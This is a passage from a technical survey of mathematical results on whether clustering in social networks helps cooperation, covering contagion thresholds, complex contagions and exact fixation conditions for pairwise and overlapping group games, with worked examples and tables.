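Beliefs about influence can produce a threshold without guilt. Huberman and Glance, in *Diversity and Collective Action*, assume that each member of a group expects his own choice to encourage similar choices by others. He expects a stronger effect when many already cooperate and a weaker one when the group is large. In a group of n, where a contribution costs c and yields b divided equally among all, he then cooperates if the share of cooperators he perceives is above

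(nc − b)/[Hα(b − c)],

where H is how far ahead he looks and α is how often he reconsiders. For each point contributed in the running example, n = 6, b = 2.4 and c = 1. If a player looks ahead ten decisions, so that Hα = 10, the threshold is 0.26, and two contributors in six are enough. With the same b and c, a group of 17 has a threshold above 1, which no level of cooperation can meet.

For these numbers, groups of 6 to 16 can settle in either full cooperation or full defection, depending on where they start. Huberman and Glance add uncertainty about what others are doing and find that groups can stay for a long time in a state that cannot last, then switch abruptly to cooperation or to defection. The threshold depends entirely on players believing that their choices influence others, because a self-interested player who didn't believe this would free ride.

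### How cohesive groups block the spread

When neighbours' choices depend on each other in this way, a general theory of contagion applies. *Contagion* (Morris 2000) considers an infinite population in which everyone has a limited number of neighbours and must choose one of two actions towards all of them. Action 1 is a best response if at least a share q of a player's neighbours choose it. With the guilt payoffs above, cooperation is action 1 and q = c/g.

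Morris calls a group p-cohesive if every member has at least a share p of his neighbours inside the group. If all members of a group play action 0 and each has more than a share 1 − q of his neighbours inside it, then less than a share q of any member's neighbours can ever play action 1, so no member switches, whatever happens outside. Morris also proves that, apart from borderline values of q, an action can spread from some finite set of players to the whole population unless sufficiently cohesive groups block it.

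The theorem applies equally to cooperation and defection. Under the rule of 3 in 5, a group whose members all take the same action, and each have at least three neighbours inside the group, will keep to that action whatever outsiders do, whether it is cooperation or defection. A separate clique, in which all five of each member's neighbours are inside, is as cohesive as a group can be. This symmetry is the general form of the objection that conditional cooperation can sustain defection as well as cooperation.

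Morris defines the contagion threshold of a network as the largest q at which an action can spread from a finite set of people to everybody, and proves that it is at most 1/2 on any network. The limit follows from counting ties. Under the rule of 3 in 5, each new cooperator has at least three ties to existing cooperators and at most two to defectors, so each one reduces the number of ties between cooperators and defectors by at least one. Ten initial cooperators have at most 50 such ties, so they can never recruit more than 50 people, with or without triangles. In terms of guilt, cooperation can spread without limit only if g is at least 2c.

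Below that ceiling, the pattern of ties makes a large difference. The next table pairs the contagion thresholds from Morris's examples with each network's clustering coefficient.

| Network | Neighbours | Clustering coefficient | Contagion threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line, nearest person on each side | 2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Line, nearest two on each side | 4 | 0.5 | 1/2 |
| Square lattice | 4 | 0 | 1/4 |
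| Square lattice with diagonals | 8 | 0.43 | 3/8 |
| Fully connected regions of four, arranged in a line | 5 | 0.3 | 1/5 |
| Hierarchy, four subordinates each | 5 | 0 | 1/5 |

Adding the diagonals to a square lattice creates triangles and makes contagion easier. But the regions of four have many triangles and the hierarchy has none, and an action spreads through either only if a single neighbour's example is enough. Contagion depends on whether neighbourhoods overlap in a continuous chain, as on the line with two neighbours on each side, or fall mostly within separate groups, as in the regions. The clustering coefficient does not distinguish between these cases.

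Morris explains the advantage of overlap by how fast the number of people within k steps of a given person grows with k. If it grows exponentially, an action that spreads fast at first soon reaches people who have few ties to one another, and stalls. Growth is slower if many of a person's neighbours' neighbours are already that person's neighbours. If the network is also sufficiently uniform, the contagion threshold is then close to 1/2. Slow growth also allows both actions to persist side by side for any q between the contagion threshold and one minus that threshold. On the square lattice with diagonals, cooperative and uncooperative neighbourhoods can therefore coexist indefinitely if q lies between 3/8 and 5/8.

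These thresholds apply when the action spreads from a finite core. It may spread more easily when a small random share of the whole population starts with it. Morris cites work by Lee and Valentinyi suggesting that the threshold on the square lattice would then be 1/2 instead of 1/4.

### Behaviour that needs several examples

Sociologists reached a more optimistic view of clustering by studying how behaviour spreads. In *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, Centola and Macy (2007) distinguish simple contagions, which need one source, from complex contagions, which need two or more. A person can catch a cold or learn a football score from one contact, but may need several before joining a strike or adopting an unproven technology, because others' participation makes the effort worthwhile, lends the idea credibility, makes it socially acceptable or generates excitement. The first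 of these mechanisms applies directly to public goods, since the return on a contribution may depend on how many people have already contributed.

Triangles help a complex contagion spread. If two neighbours adopt a behaviour that requires two examples, the next adopter must know both of them, so the three form a triangle. On a ring where everyone has ties to the nearest two people on each side, there is such a person at each end of the pair, and the behaviour travels around the ring. A single random tie to the far side would carry a cold but not this behaviour. A shortcut for the behaviour needs three ties, two to persuade the first person and one more to help him persuade the next. Centola and Macy call such a set of ties a wide bridge. *Complex contagions* (2022) repeats this argument and adds that close relationships naturally form wide bridges because they are clustered.

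Random ties are not always harmful in this theory. On a ring where each person has ten neighbours, the bridge between adjacent neighbourhoods contains 15 ties, but a behaviour that people adopt after seeing two examples needs only three of them to cross. Rewiring some of the others to distant parts of the network can speed up the spread. Too much rewiring, though, breaks the local bridges before it creates useful new ones. In Centola and Macy's simulations of 40,000 people on a square lattice with diagonals, complex contagions suddenly went from succeeding in almost every run to succeeding in almost none as rewiring increased.

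The contagion argument only partly supports the claim that clustering promotes cooperation, because its main model has people adopt a behaviour and keep it, whereas contributors can stop at any time. Suppose that people on a ring each have four neighbours, two on each side, and contribute in each round if at least two neighbours did so in the last one. Two adjacent contributors among defectors do not spread cooperation. Each sees only one contributor and stops, while the people on either side of them start, and in the next round the roles reverse. Three contributors in a row do spread it, at a rate of two people per round. But if people instead contribute only when at least three neighbours did, two defecting neighbours are enough to make a player defect. Three defectors in a row then spread defection through a cooperative ring in the same way, because the ring's overlapping triangles spread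 whichever behaviour needs fewer neighbours to trigger it.

Later work has also narrowed the claim for behaviours that people keep. *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off between reach and reinforcement* (Wan, Riedl and Lazer, 2024) replaces the strict threshold with two probabilities. Each exposure leads to adoption with a low probability until a person has met a set number of adopters, and with a higher probability after that. Clustered ties deliver more reinforcement, while random ties reach more people. In the simulations, clustered networks spread the behaviour to at least 5 per cent more of the population in at most 22 per cent of the combinations of the two probabilities. That figure describes a range of assumptions, not how often such behaviour occurs, but Wan and colleagues argue that the favourable cases are also unrealistic. For clustering to have this advantage,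 the higher probability had to be nearly twice the lower one, and they report that studies of peer influence rarely find a ratio above two.

In their model, clustering also has less of an advantage the longer adopters influence their neighbours. On a random network, a behaviour keeps spreading without any reinforcement if each adopter persuades at least one further person on average. By their formula, an adopter with five neighbours needs a 25 per cent chance of persuading a neighbour at each exposure if he influences them for one round, but a chance of under 3 per cent if he influences them for ten.

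*Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (Eckles, Mossel and colleagues, 2018) shows that a small chance of adopting a behaviour after only one example can reverse Centola and Macy's result. The paper compares the ring with four neighbours each with a version that keeps the ties to adjacent people and replaces the rest with random ones. A behaviour that strictly needs two examples cannot cross the rewired network. If people sometimes adopt after one example, the behaviour first spreads along the ring from neighbour to neighbour. Once a long enough stretch has adopted it, two random ties from that stretch are likely to reach the same distant person, and a new outbreak starts there. In a large population of n people, the behaviour spreads faster on the rewired network if the probability of adopting after one example is well above 1/√n, which is 1 per cent for 10,000 people.

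They found the same in simulations on real social networks from Chinese, Indian and Ugandan villages and American universities. Adding random ties shortened the average time to spread more than adding ties that close triangles did. In the Chinese villages, the spread was slower with 25 per cent more triangle-closing ties than with 10 per cent more random ties.

However, this reversal depends on people mostly keeping a behaviour they have adopted. The stretch of early adopters has to survive long enough for the random ties to matter, and the proof requires the chance of giving up in any round to be well below 1/√n. Eckles and colleagues accept that if people reconsider from scratch each time, occasional adoption after one example is not enough to overturn Centola and Macy's conclusion. Buying a product is close to lasting adoption, but contributing to a public good round by round is much closer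 to reconsidering each time. The newer results on adoption therefore weaken the case for clustering less in repeated dilemmas than in the spread of innovations.

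## Exact results for games played in pairs

The assortment argument includes the help that cooperators receive from one another but omits competition between neighbours, for breeding places in biology or for imitators in a social network. Models that include both are harder to solve, but mathematicians have found exact solutions for games played in pairs. These solutions give a definite answer about how triangles affect cooperation.

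### Help and competition in the same neighbourhood

Taylor (1992), in *Altruism in viscous populations*, set out to explain a simulation by Wilson, Pollock and Dugatkin. Females on a grid helped their neighbours, and their offspring could settle nearby. Altruism did no better than in a completely mixed population, no matter how many offspring stayed close.

Taylor found the same result in a model simple enough to solve by hand. N females breed on each of many patches. An altruist incurs a cost c and produces a total benefit b, which all N females on her patch, including her, share equally. The females then have offspring and die. A fraction s of the offspring stay on the patch, and the rest move to distant patches. The offspring on each patch then compete for its N breeding places.

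Let R be the average relatedness between a female and the offspring born on her patch, including her own. In the asexual version, two such offspring have the same mother with probability 1/N. Otherwise they are related only if both mothers were born on the patch, which has probability s². Hence

R = 1/N + ((N − 1)/N) × s²R.

In the running example, N = 6, b = 2.4 and c = 1. If 90 per cent of offspring stay, R is 0.51.

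- The altruist loses 1 unit of her own offspring and creates 2.4 units with relatedness 0.51, which are worth 1.23 to her. So far she is ahead by 0.23, as the assortment argument would predict.
- The patch now has 1.4 extra units of offspring. Of these, 90 per cent stay and displace others from the breeding places, and 90 per cent of those displaced are natives with relatedness 0.51. This costs her 0.58.

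The total is −0.35, so altruism declines. In general the total equals

(1 − s²R) × (b/N − c).

The first factor is always positive, so the sign depends only on b/N − c, the altruist's own share of the benefit minus her cost. Here it is −0.6, the same amount a contributor in the running example loses on each point in a single round. If more offspring stay at home, relatedness and local competition both rise, and their effects cancel.

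Hamilton had already seen part of the problem in 1971, when he remarked that a population without long-range migration or room to expand "is rather hostile to altruism" (quoted in a companion paper, Taylor 1992). *Genetic relatedness in viscous populations* (1994) keeps Hamilton's rule but measures relatedness relative to the local competitors. An altruist then gains only if she is more closely related to those she helps than to those who lose out.

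The cancellation also depends on timing. Suppose each of Taylor's six females has four offspring, and these 24 help one another just before they disperse. Altruism then spreads if b is more than 6c, even though each altruist gets back only b/24, because the extra offspring compete mostly elsewhere.

### Copying a neighbour who does well

On a network, the copying rule determines who competes with whom. Under the most studied rule, death–birth updating, a randomly chosen player dies at each step and the neighbours compete to fill the empty place with a copy of themselves. In social terms, a random player gives up their behaviour and copies a neighbour, favouring those with high payoffs.

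Exact results usually assume weak selection, under which payoffs have only a small effect on who is copied. A neighbour's chance of being copied is proportional to 1 + w × payoff, where w is close to zero. If w is 0.001 in the running example, a free rider who earned 30 points has a weight of 1.030 and a lone contributor who earned 4 has a weight of 1.004. The calculation starts from purely random copying, where a lone cooperator takes over with probability 1/N, and determines whether payoffs raise or lower that probability.

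Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, found that under death–birth updating in a large population, selection favours cooperation if

b/c > k,

where k is the degree. A donation must therefore be worth more than k times its cost to the recipient.

Suppose a vacant place has one cooperator and one defector among its neighbours, and each of them has k − 1 other neighbours. Ohtsuki and colleagues calculate that local copying soon gives the cooperator, on average, exactly one more cooperating neighbour than the defector has. That extra neighbour is worth b to the cooperator, who also pays c for each of k neighbours. The cooperator therefore earns more than the defector if b > ck.

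Contributors in the running example need 1.5 extra contributing neighbours to break even. Copying supplies only one, which leaves them 2 points behind.

The 2006 derivation assumes a network without triangles, so it cannot show whether triangles matter. It uses pair approximation, which tracks how often neighbouring pairs hold each combination of behaviours and estimates everything else from those frequencies. Ohtsuki and colleagues note that the method describes infinite trees, which have no loops, and that they expected some discrepancy on other networks. The rule fitted their simulations of 100 and 500 players well, though somewhat less well at high degree, where b/c > k was still necessary for selection to favour cooperation.

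### Out-earning the players two steps away

Allen, Lippner and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure*, removed the restriction to trees with a condition that holds on any connected network, with or without triangles, if selection is weak. The condition is that a cooperator must earn more on average than a random player two steps away. Players two steps apart compete to be copied by the neighbour they share.

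The calculation traces each player's behaviour back to the neighbour he copied it from, then to the neighbour that player had copied, and so on. These lines of descent are random walks on the network, and two players must behave alike if their lines have met. Let t₁ be the expected time that two neighbours spend behaving differently before one behaviour takes over, and let t₂ and t₃ be the corresponding times for players at the two ends of a random walk of two and three steps. If the walk ends where it started, the time is zero.

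Compared with a player two steps away, the cooperator pays the cost c for an additional time t₂. He also receives the benefit b for an additional time t₃ − t₁, because his helpers are one step from him and his rival's helpers are three steps from him. Cooperation is therefore favoured if

b/c > t₂/(t₃ − t₁),

provided that t₃ is greater than t₁. If it isn't, no benefit is large enough.

It might seem that triangles must affect t₃, since they determine how often a walk of three steps ends where it began. But Allen and colleagues derive each time from the one before it. On a regular network of N players, the relation is

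next time = current time + N × (chance that a walk of the current length has returned) − 1.

For 24 players with five neighbours each:

- A walk of no steps is at its starting point with certainty, so t₁ = 0 + 24 − 1 = 23.
- A walk of one step never is, so t₂ = 23 + 0 − 1 = 22.
- A walk of two steps returns if the neighbour it reaches picks the starting player out of his own five neighbours, which has probability 1/5. So t₃ = 22 + 4.8 − 1 = 25.8.

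A triangle lets a walk return to its starting node in three steps, so it would first affect t₄, which does not appear in the exact results for games played in pairs.

Triangles affect t₃ in two ways, which again cancel exactly. In a triangle, a cooperator's rival may also be his neighbour and receive his help, which reduces t₃. But triangles keep copies of a behaviour within the same small group, so players in different groups disagree for longer, which increases t₃. Suppose we remove one tie from each of the four cliques of six and use the loose ends to connect the cliques in a ring. Everyone still has five neighbours, and the clustering coefficient is 0.8. About 13 per cent of three-step walks now end where they began, compared with none on a network without triangles. When a walk ends at someone else, the expected time of disagreement is 29.6 instead of 25.8, but the average over all walks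 is still 25.8.

What does matter in large networks is how often choices are returned. If a player picks a neighbour at random, that neighbour picks him with some probability, which is 1/k on a regular network. Allen and colleagues show that in large networks where no single player is too dominant, the threshold is one divided by a weighted average of this probability. It falls if pairs concentrate on each other. If everyone has one close partner with tie strength v and four other neighbours with tie strength 1, the threshold in a large population is

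(v + 4)²/(v² + 4).

This threshold is 5 when v = 1 and 3.2 when v = 4. The running example's ratio of 3.33 is just above the second value, so with v = 4 a donation game with that ratio favours cooperation if the population has more than 112 players. Whether a player's close partner also knows his other neighbours makes no difference.

### The threshold for regular networks

Putting the three times into the general condition gives the exact threshold for a regular network of N players with degree d:

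b/c > d(N − 2)/(N − 2d).

The formula has no term for clustering. Taylor, Day and Wild obtained it in 2007 for networks with a high degree of symmetry. In *Sharp benefit-to-cost rules for the evolution of cooperation on regular graphs*, Chen (2013) proved it for every connected regular network, regardless of how its triangles are arranged. It also holds for any number of initial cooperators if they are placed at random.

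For large N the threshold approaches d, which confirms the rule of 2006. In small populations it is higher. With 100 players of degree 10 it is 12.25, which helps explain why the simulations fell short of the simple rule at high degree. With 24 players it rises steeply:

| Neighbours per player | Threshold for b/c, 24 players |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 7.9 |
| 8 | 22 |
| 11 | 121 |
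| 12 or more | never favoured |

The formula applies to the neighbourhood game because that game is a sum of donation games. In the running example, contributing fully is equivalent to donating in five separate games, one with each neighbour, each with cost c = 1.2 and benefit b = 4. Everyone receives the fixed 10 points, so they don't affect the comparison. The ratio b/c is therefore 3.33, far below the threshold of 7.86.

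Selection thus works against contributors on every connected network of 24 players with five neighbours, from a random one to the ring of cliques. Chen's formula also gives the size of the effect. A lone contributor's chance of taking over is approximately

1/24 − 1.58w.

With w = 0.001 it falls from 4.17 to 4.01 per cent. The same holds for all these networks.

A high enough return would favour contributors, but a larger population would not, because the threshold never falls below 5. If each point contributed returns m to the giver and m to each of the d neighbours, b/c is dm/(1 − m). Contributors in a group of 24 then need m to be above 0.61, whereas m is 0.4 in the running example. In a very large population they need m to be above 0.5, whatever the degree, because each extra neighbour raises the threshold but also adds another beneficiary of the same contribution.

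The formula doesn't cover the four completely separate cliques, because behaviour can't spread between them and a lone contributor can never take over the population. Within a single clique of six, cooperation is never favoured. But Allen and colleagues also solve the case of equal-sized islands, which are cliques joined by extremely weak ties. For four islands of six players, their formula gives a threshold of 7.86, the same as for a random network of the same degree.

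### Networks with unequal numbers of neighbours

On irregular networks, the general condition weights players by their position, and the weights depend on the whole network. Triangles can therefore affect the threshold indirectly, but not in a consistent direction. The next table shows networks that Allen and colleagues solved, with payoffs averaged over a player's ties. A star has a hub tied to many outer members who have no other ties, and the other networks are modified stars. All figures are for a large number of outer members.

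| Network | Average degree | Clustering coefficient | Threshold for b/c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 2 | 0 | never favoured |
| Two stars, joined at their hubs | 2 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Star with outer members tied in pairs | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Star with outer members tied in a ring | 4 | 0.67 | 7.7 |

On a star, the players one step and three steps away are the same people on average, so t₃ equals t₁ and no benefit is large enough to favor cooperation. Tying outer members together creates triangles and makes cooperation possible. But joining two stars with one tie between their hubs helps cooperation far more without creating any triangles, so the first comparison alone does not show that clustering promotes cooperation.

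Allen and colleagues also calculated the threshold for 1.3 million random networks of 100 to 150 players. Cooperation could be favoured on 71 per cent of them, but only if the ratio was above the average degree. The threshold varied widely among networks with the same average degree, and also among some small networks whose players had exactly the same numbers of neighbours. Features other than degree may therefore matter on irregular networks, but these results don't identify clustering as one of them.

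### Cooperators who start together

The regular-network threshold assumes that there is initially one cooperator, or several placed at random. Chen, McAvoy and Nowak (2016), in *Fixation probabilities for any configuration of two strategies on regular graphs*, give a formula for any starting arrangement, and in this formula triangles do affect the result. The formula can be applied to four cooperators on the ring of cliques, where four members of each clique have ties only within it.

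- If the cooperators are those four members of one clique, the threshold is 5.98.
- If their places are random, it is 7.86, as on every other network in the comparison.
- If one such member in each clique cooperates, it is 8.64.

On a network of the same size and degree without triangles, no placement of four cooperators has a threshold below 6.79. Triangles let cooperators form a more compact group with fewer ties to defectors, which lowers the threshold. The formula gives the same threshold if the roles are reversed, so selection also favours cooperation at a lower ratio if the initial defectors form a compact group among cooperators.

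This is limited support for the claim that clustering helps. The effect requires that someone, or some earlier process, has placed the cooperators together. It also fades as the population grows, because the threshold approaches the degree for every starting arrangement. The threshold always stays above the degree, so the running example's 3.33 is still too low.

### Comparing oneself with a neighbour

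All these thresholds assume death–birth updating, where a player ignores his own payoff. Under pairwise comparison, a player picks one neighbour at random. The higher that neighbour's payoff is relative to his own, the more likely he is to copy the neighbour's strategy.

Cooperation is then never favoured on a regular network. The rivals are now neighbours, so a cooperator must earn more than the players one step away. He pays the cost for an additional time t₁, and the extra time for which he receives help is t₂ − t₁. With t₁ = N − 1 and t₂ = N − 2, his overall advantage is

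−c(N − 1) − b.

This is negative for every positive b and c, and a larger benefit makes it more negative. A cooperator and its rival tend to receive the same help, but only the cooperator bears the cost. Apart from the rival, the cooperator tends to have one more cooperating neighbour, but the rival makes up the difference by having the cooperator as a neighbour. Cooperation fails for the same reason under birth–death updating, where a successful player is chosen first and then replaces a random neighbour. Chen and colleagues prove that under this rule selection opposes cooperation from every starting arrangement on a regular network.

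Wang and colleagues, who study imitation with incomplete information, connect these rules in one formula, in which a player sees the payoffs of some of his neighbours and gives his own payoff a certain weight. The table applies this formula to 24 players with five neighbours each.

| Neighbours whose payoffs he sees | Ignores his own payoff | Treats his own payoff like a neighbour's |
|---|---|---|
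| 1 | payoffs have no effect | never favoured |
| 2 | 7.9 | 49 |
| 3 | 7.9 | 20.2 |
| 4 | 7.9 | 15.1 |
| 5 | 7.9 | 13 |

The bottom right entry is for the imitation rule of Ohtsuki and colleagues, which has a threshold of k + 2 in a large population. Small changes in what a player looks at can raise the threshold from 7.9 to 49 or rule out cooperation, while replacing a random network with a ring of cliques doesn't change the threshold in any row. Using these models to predict whether real people will cooperate therefore requires much better knowledge of how people copy each other than of how many triangles their network contains.

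### Clustering as an aid to the majority

In a donation game under weak selection, one behaviour eventually takes over. Other two-person games allow both to persist, and clustering can then affect how common each is. *Evolutionary game on networks with high clustering coefficient* (Morita, 2015) studies the snowdrift game, in which two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift. Clearing it is worth b to each driver and costs c, which they share if both shovel. A driver prefers to leave the work to the other, but would rather shovel alone than stay stuck. This is not a social dilemma in the strict sense, because cooperating is the better reply to a defector.

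Morita compared regular networks with the same degree but different clustering coefficients under four copying rules: death–birth, birth–death, imitation, and local competition between two neighbours. Under all four, clustering increased the share of whichever behaviour was already more common. With four neighbours and either birth–death updating or local competition, his formula gives the following percentages of cooperators.

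| b/c | No clustering | Coefficient 0.25 | Coefficient 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.61 | 60 | 63 | 75 |
| 1.41 | 40 | 37 | 25 |

Cooperators are in the majority if b/c exceeds 1.5 under these two rules, 1.19 under imitation, and 1.1 under death–birth updating. These thresholds do not depend on clustering.

This happens because clustering increases assortment. When each player has four neighbours and the network has no triangles, ties between a cooperator and a defector are two thirds as common as expected by chance. With a clustering coefficient of 0.5, they are one third as common. Players then mostly meet others who behave as they do, so coexistence is harder to maintain and the less common behaviour becomes rarer. If the coefficient exceeds 2/3, only one behaviour survives.

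Morita concludes that clustering has no influence in the prisoner's dilemma. Either cooperators or defectors take over, depending on whether b/c is above or below a threshold (k for death–birth updating, k + 2 for imitation), so there is no mixed population whose majority clustering could enlarge. He takes these thresholds from the standard pair approximation, which ignores triangles, so his argument alone would be open to doubt, but the exact results for regular networks support it.

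His evidence for the snowdrift game is less complete, because the formulas for death–birth updating and imitation are conjectures based on an analogy with the other two rules. They agreed well with his simulations of 10,000 players. Those simulations used w = 0.5, which is not especially weak selection, so the pattern may hold more widely than the theory behind it. On a square lattice, which has no triangles, the results looked like those for a clustering coefficient of 0.5. Morita attributes this to loops of four or more players, which also lead copied behaviour back to where it came from.

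The exact theory can say more about games that resemble coordination. Allen and colleagues show that for any two-person game under weak selection, cooperators are more likely to take over a population of defectors than the reverse if

σ × (payoff when both cooperate) + (payoff of cooperating alone) > (payoff of defecting alone) + σ × (payoff when both defect).

The number σ depends only on the network and the copying rule. Under death–birth updating it follows from the donation-game threshold, so on regular networks it doesn't depend on clustering either. For 24 players with five neighbours each, σ is 1.29.

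Suppose free riders in the running example feel guilt worth g points for each contributing neighbour. The condition becomes

1.29 × 2.8 − 1.2 > 4 − g,

so contributors have the better chance if g is above about 1.6. In a population of 24 where everyone is everyone else's neighbour, σ is 0.92 and g must be above 2.6. Having few neighbours makes a considerable difference to people with a conscience, but whether those neighbours know one another still makes none.

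### What weak selection leaves out

Chen's theorem describes the part of the effect that is proportional to w. The remaining error is at most a constant times w², and the constant depends on the network. Triangles may therefore matter once payoffs have more than a slight influence, but the theorem does not determine how strong that influence must be. Allen and colleagues found their threshold highly accurate in simulations where cooperating reduced a player's weight by 2.5 per cent, but they tested only a few kinds of network.

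Payoffs could easily have a stronger influence in the running example. If people copied others in proportion to points earned, a lone free rider with 30 points would be copied 1.5 times as often as a contributing neighbour with 20.

Strong selection can also prevent either behaviour from taking over. *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity* (Wang, Li and Szolnoki, 2026) gives the example of a prisoner's dilemma on a lattice of 10,000 players. When payoffs had little influence, the population drifted almost at random until one behaviour had taken over. When payoffs had ten times as much influence, cooperators and defectors continued to coexist in shifting patches. For such a population, the long-run share of cooperators is a much more useful measure than the chance of takeover.

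A result for one game can also fail to hold when people play more than one. *Evolution of cooperation in multiplex interaction networks* (2026) combines a prisoner's dilemma on one network with a snowdrift game on another and lets players copy both behaviours together. Under weak selection, each game had the same level of cooperation as when people played only that game. Under stronger selection, both games had less, most noticeably at intermediate strengths.

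No comparable theory exists for strong selection on arbitrary networks. Allen and colleagues cite a proof that no efficient general method can decide which behaviour succeeds there unless P = NP, in which case a large class of computing problems that seem hard would be easy. Even under weak selection, irregular networks require heavy computation, and Wang, Li and Szolnoki report that the largest population in the published work is about 5,000. A laptop can simulate 160,000 players on a lattice at any strength of selection.

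## Exact results for games played in overlapping groups

In the overlapping-group game, the exact threshold for cooperation includes the clustering coefficient. A player's contributions reach his neighbours' neighbours, so it matters whether those people are also his direct neighbours. Triangles do not appear in the exact results for pairwise games because a player's help goes only to his direct neighbours.

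### Three contributors in a chain and in a triangle

In the overlapping version of the running example, a contributor gives 0.67 points to each member of each of his six groups, himself included.

Suppose X, Y and Z contribute and everyone else free rides. Y is tied to both X and Z. X and Z are tied to each other in the triangle but not in the chain. Everyone has five neighbours in both cases, and there are no other triangles or squares nearby.

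| Points earned by | Chain | Triangle |
|---|---|---|
| Y | 6.7 | 8 |
| X and Z, each | 6 | 8 |
| A free rider next to Y | 12.7 | 12.7 |
| That free rider's other neighbours | 10.7 | 10.7 |

Y has the same two contributing neighbours in both columns, and in the neighbourhood game he would earn 12 points either way. In the overlapping-groups game he earns more in the triangle because X and Z also contribute to each other's groups, and Y belongs to both.

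When the free rider next to Y updates under the death–birth rule, he copies either Y or one of his other neighbours, who earn 10.7. In the chain, Y earns 4 points less than these neighbours, but in the triangle only 2.7 less.

But the triangle also makes free riding more profitable. If Z stops contributing, he earns 14 points in the triangle, compared with 12 in the chain. Determining which effect is stronger requires the exact theory.

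### The threshold that contains the clustering coefficient

Wang, Zhou and colleagues use the disagreement times t₁, t₂ and t₃ from the theory of pair games. For the group game they also need t₄, the expected time that players at the two ends of a four-step walk spend behaving differently.

To see why, pick one of a player's six groups at random and then one of its six members at random. The member's contribution, multiplied by the growth factor, is on average what the player receives. Each pick either stays put or moves to a neighbour. With probability 1/36 neither moves, with probability 10/36 one does, and with probability 25/36 both do, which is a walk of two steps. Under death–birth updating the player's rival is himself two steps away, so the rival's most distant benefactors are four steps away. With a as the growth factor, selection favours contributing if

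a × [t₂ + 10(t₃ − t₁) + 25(t₄ − t₂)]/36 > t₂.

Of these times, only t₄ depends on triangles, and it rises with clustering. Players four steps apart disagree for longer on a clustered network, so a contributor's benefactors are more likely than his rival's to be contributors.

Two networks of 24 players with five neighbours each show the size of the effect:

- In the first, people sit in a ring and have ties to those one, three and twelve places away. There are no triangles, t₄ is 24.8 and the threshold for a is 6.6.
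- In the second, twelve pairs sit in a ring, and each person has ties to his partner and to both members of the pairs on either side. The clustering coefficient is 0.6, t₄ is 27.1 and the threshold is 4.46.

In groups of six, contributing is a dilemma only if a is below 6. Without triangles, selection favours contributing only when a is too high for a dilemma, but with the pairs it also favours contributing in dilemmas where a is above 4.46. By the same formula, selection in a population of 24 can favour contributing in a dilemma if the clustering coefficient is above 0.125.

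For large networks that look the same from every player's position, the condition of Wang, Zhou and colleagues becomes

a > (d + 1)²/[(d − 1)C + d + 3],

where d is the degree and C the clustering coefficient. Su and others had derived the same result in 2019. The usual pair approximation does not reveal it, as Wang, Li and Szolnoki point out, because it ignores triangles.

| Network | Neighbours | C | Threshold for a | Group size |
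|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square lattice | 4 | 0 | 3.57 | 5 |
| Triangles that meet only at their corners | 4 | 1/3 | 3.13 | 5 |
| Cubic lattice | 6 | 0 | 5.44 | 7 |
| Triangular lattice | 6 | 2/5 | 4.45 | 7 |

Clustering lowers the threshold moderately, by 12.5 per cent with four neighbours and by 18 per cent with six. With four neighbours, selection favours contributing across 47 per cent of the range of growth factors that make the game a dilemma, up from 36 per cent. With six, the share rises from 26 to 42 per cent. Even with C close to 1, the threshold never falls below half the group size.

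Degree still matters a lot. Adding the diagonals to a square lattice raises C from 0 to 0.43 but also raises the threshold from 3.57 to 5.79, because groups grow from five members to nine. With eight neighbours and no triangles, the threshold would be 7.36.

Let m again be the share of each contributed point that returns to the giver, which is a/(d + 1) in the overlapping-group game. In a large population, contributors in the neighbourhood game need m above 0.5, with or without triangles. In the overlapping-group game with five neighbours, they need 0.75 when C is 0 and 0.58 when C is 0.6. The requirement approaches the neighbourhood game's 0.5 only as C approaches 1.

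So the overlapping-group game is always harder for contributors, and clustering offsets part of the added difficulty. Without triangles, two thirds of what a contributor in the running example gives to others goes to people two steps away, the people he competes with under death–birth updating.

The running example's growth factor of 2.4 is too low for selection to favour contributing on any of these networks. Among 24 players, a lone contributor's chance of taking over is about 1/24 − 2.92w without triangles and 1/24 − 2.12w in the ring of pairs, where w is the strength of selection. Triangles weaken selection against the contributor by 27 per cent but do not reverse it. In the neighbourhood game, the corresponding chance is 1/24 − 1.58w.

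### Why competition must reach two steps

The effect of triangles disappears under pairwise comparison, where rivals are direct neighbours. In the overlapping-group game, the players whose contributions benefit a rival are then at most three steps from the contributor, so the calculation stops at t₃, which triangles cannot change. The table lists the longest walk that matters in each case.

| | Rivals are neighbours | Rivals are two steps apart |
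|---|---|---|
| Help reaches neighbours only | 2 steps | 3 steps |
| Help reaches neighbours of neighbours | 3 steps | 4 steps |

Only the bottom right entry is long enough for triangles to enter, so both the help and the competition have to reach two steps.

Under pairwise comparison, the threshold on a regular network of N players is

a > (N − 1)(d + 1)/(N − d − 1).

This threshold is always above the group size, d + 1. Selection therefore never favours contributing as long as the game is a dilemma, however many triangles the network has. For 24 players with five neighbours each, the group size is six and the threshold is 7.67. Wang and Su show that the same threshold applies under birth–death updating.

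Many people presumably fall between the two rules, looking at several neighbours' payoffs as well as their own. The formula of Wang, Zhou and colleagues also covers these cases. The next table applies it to a large population in which each person has five neighbours.

| Copying rule | C = 0 | C = 0.3 | C = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores own payoff, compares two or more neighbours | 4.5 | 3.91 | 3.46 |
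| Compares all five neighbours and himself | 4.85 | 4.34 | 3.94 |
| Compares two neighbours and himself | 5.32 | 4.98 | 4.68 |
| Compares one neighbour and himself | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Raising C from 0 to 0.6 lowers the threshold by 23 per cent in the top row, 19 per cent in the second, 12 per cent in the third and not at all in the last. Triangles lower the threshold less when a player's decision depends more on comparing himself with a neighbour.

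Wang, Zhou and colleagues also report a reversal. If clustering is low enough, cooperation does better when players give their own payoff more weight and look at fewer neighbours. But this happens only if C is below

(d² + d + 2 − 2N)/[(N − 1)(d − 1)],

which is negative unless players have many neighbours for the size of the population. With 100 players and 15 neighbours each it is 0.03. Without triangles, the thresholds there run from 18.9 to 19.5 depending on the rule, in groups of only 16. A contributor would already make a profit on his own contribution at those values, and the formulas imply that this is so wherever the reversal occurs. It therefore has no bearing on social dilemmas.

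### Networks with unequal numbers of neighbours

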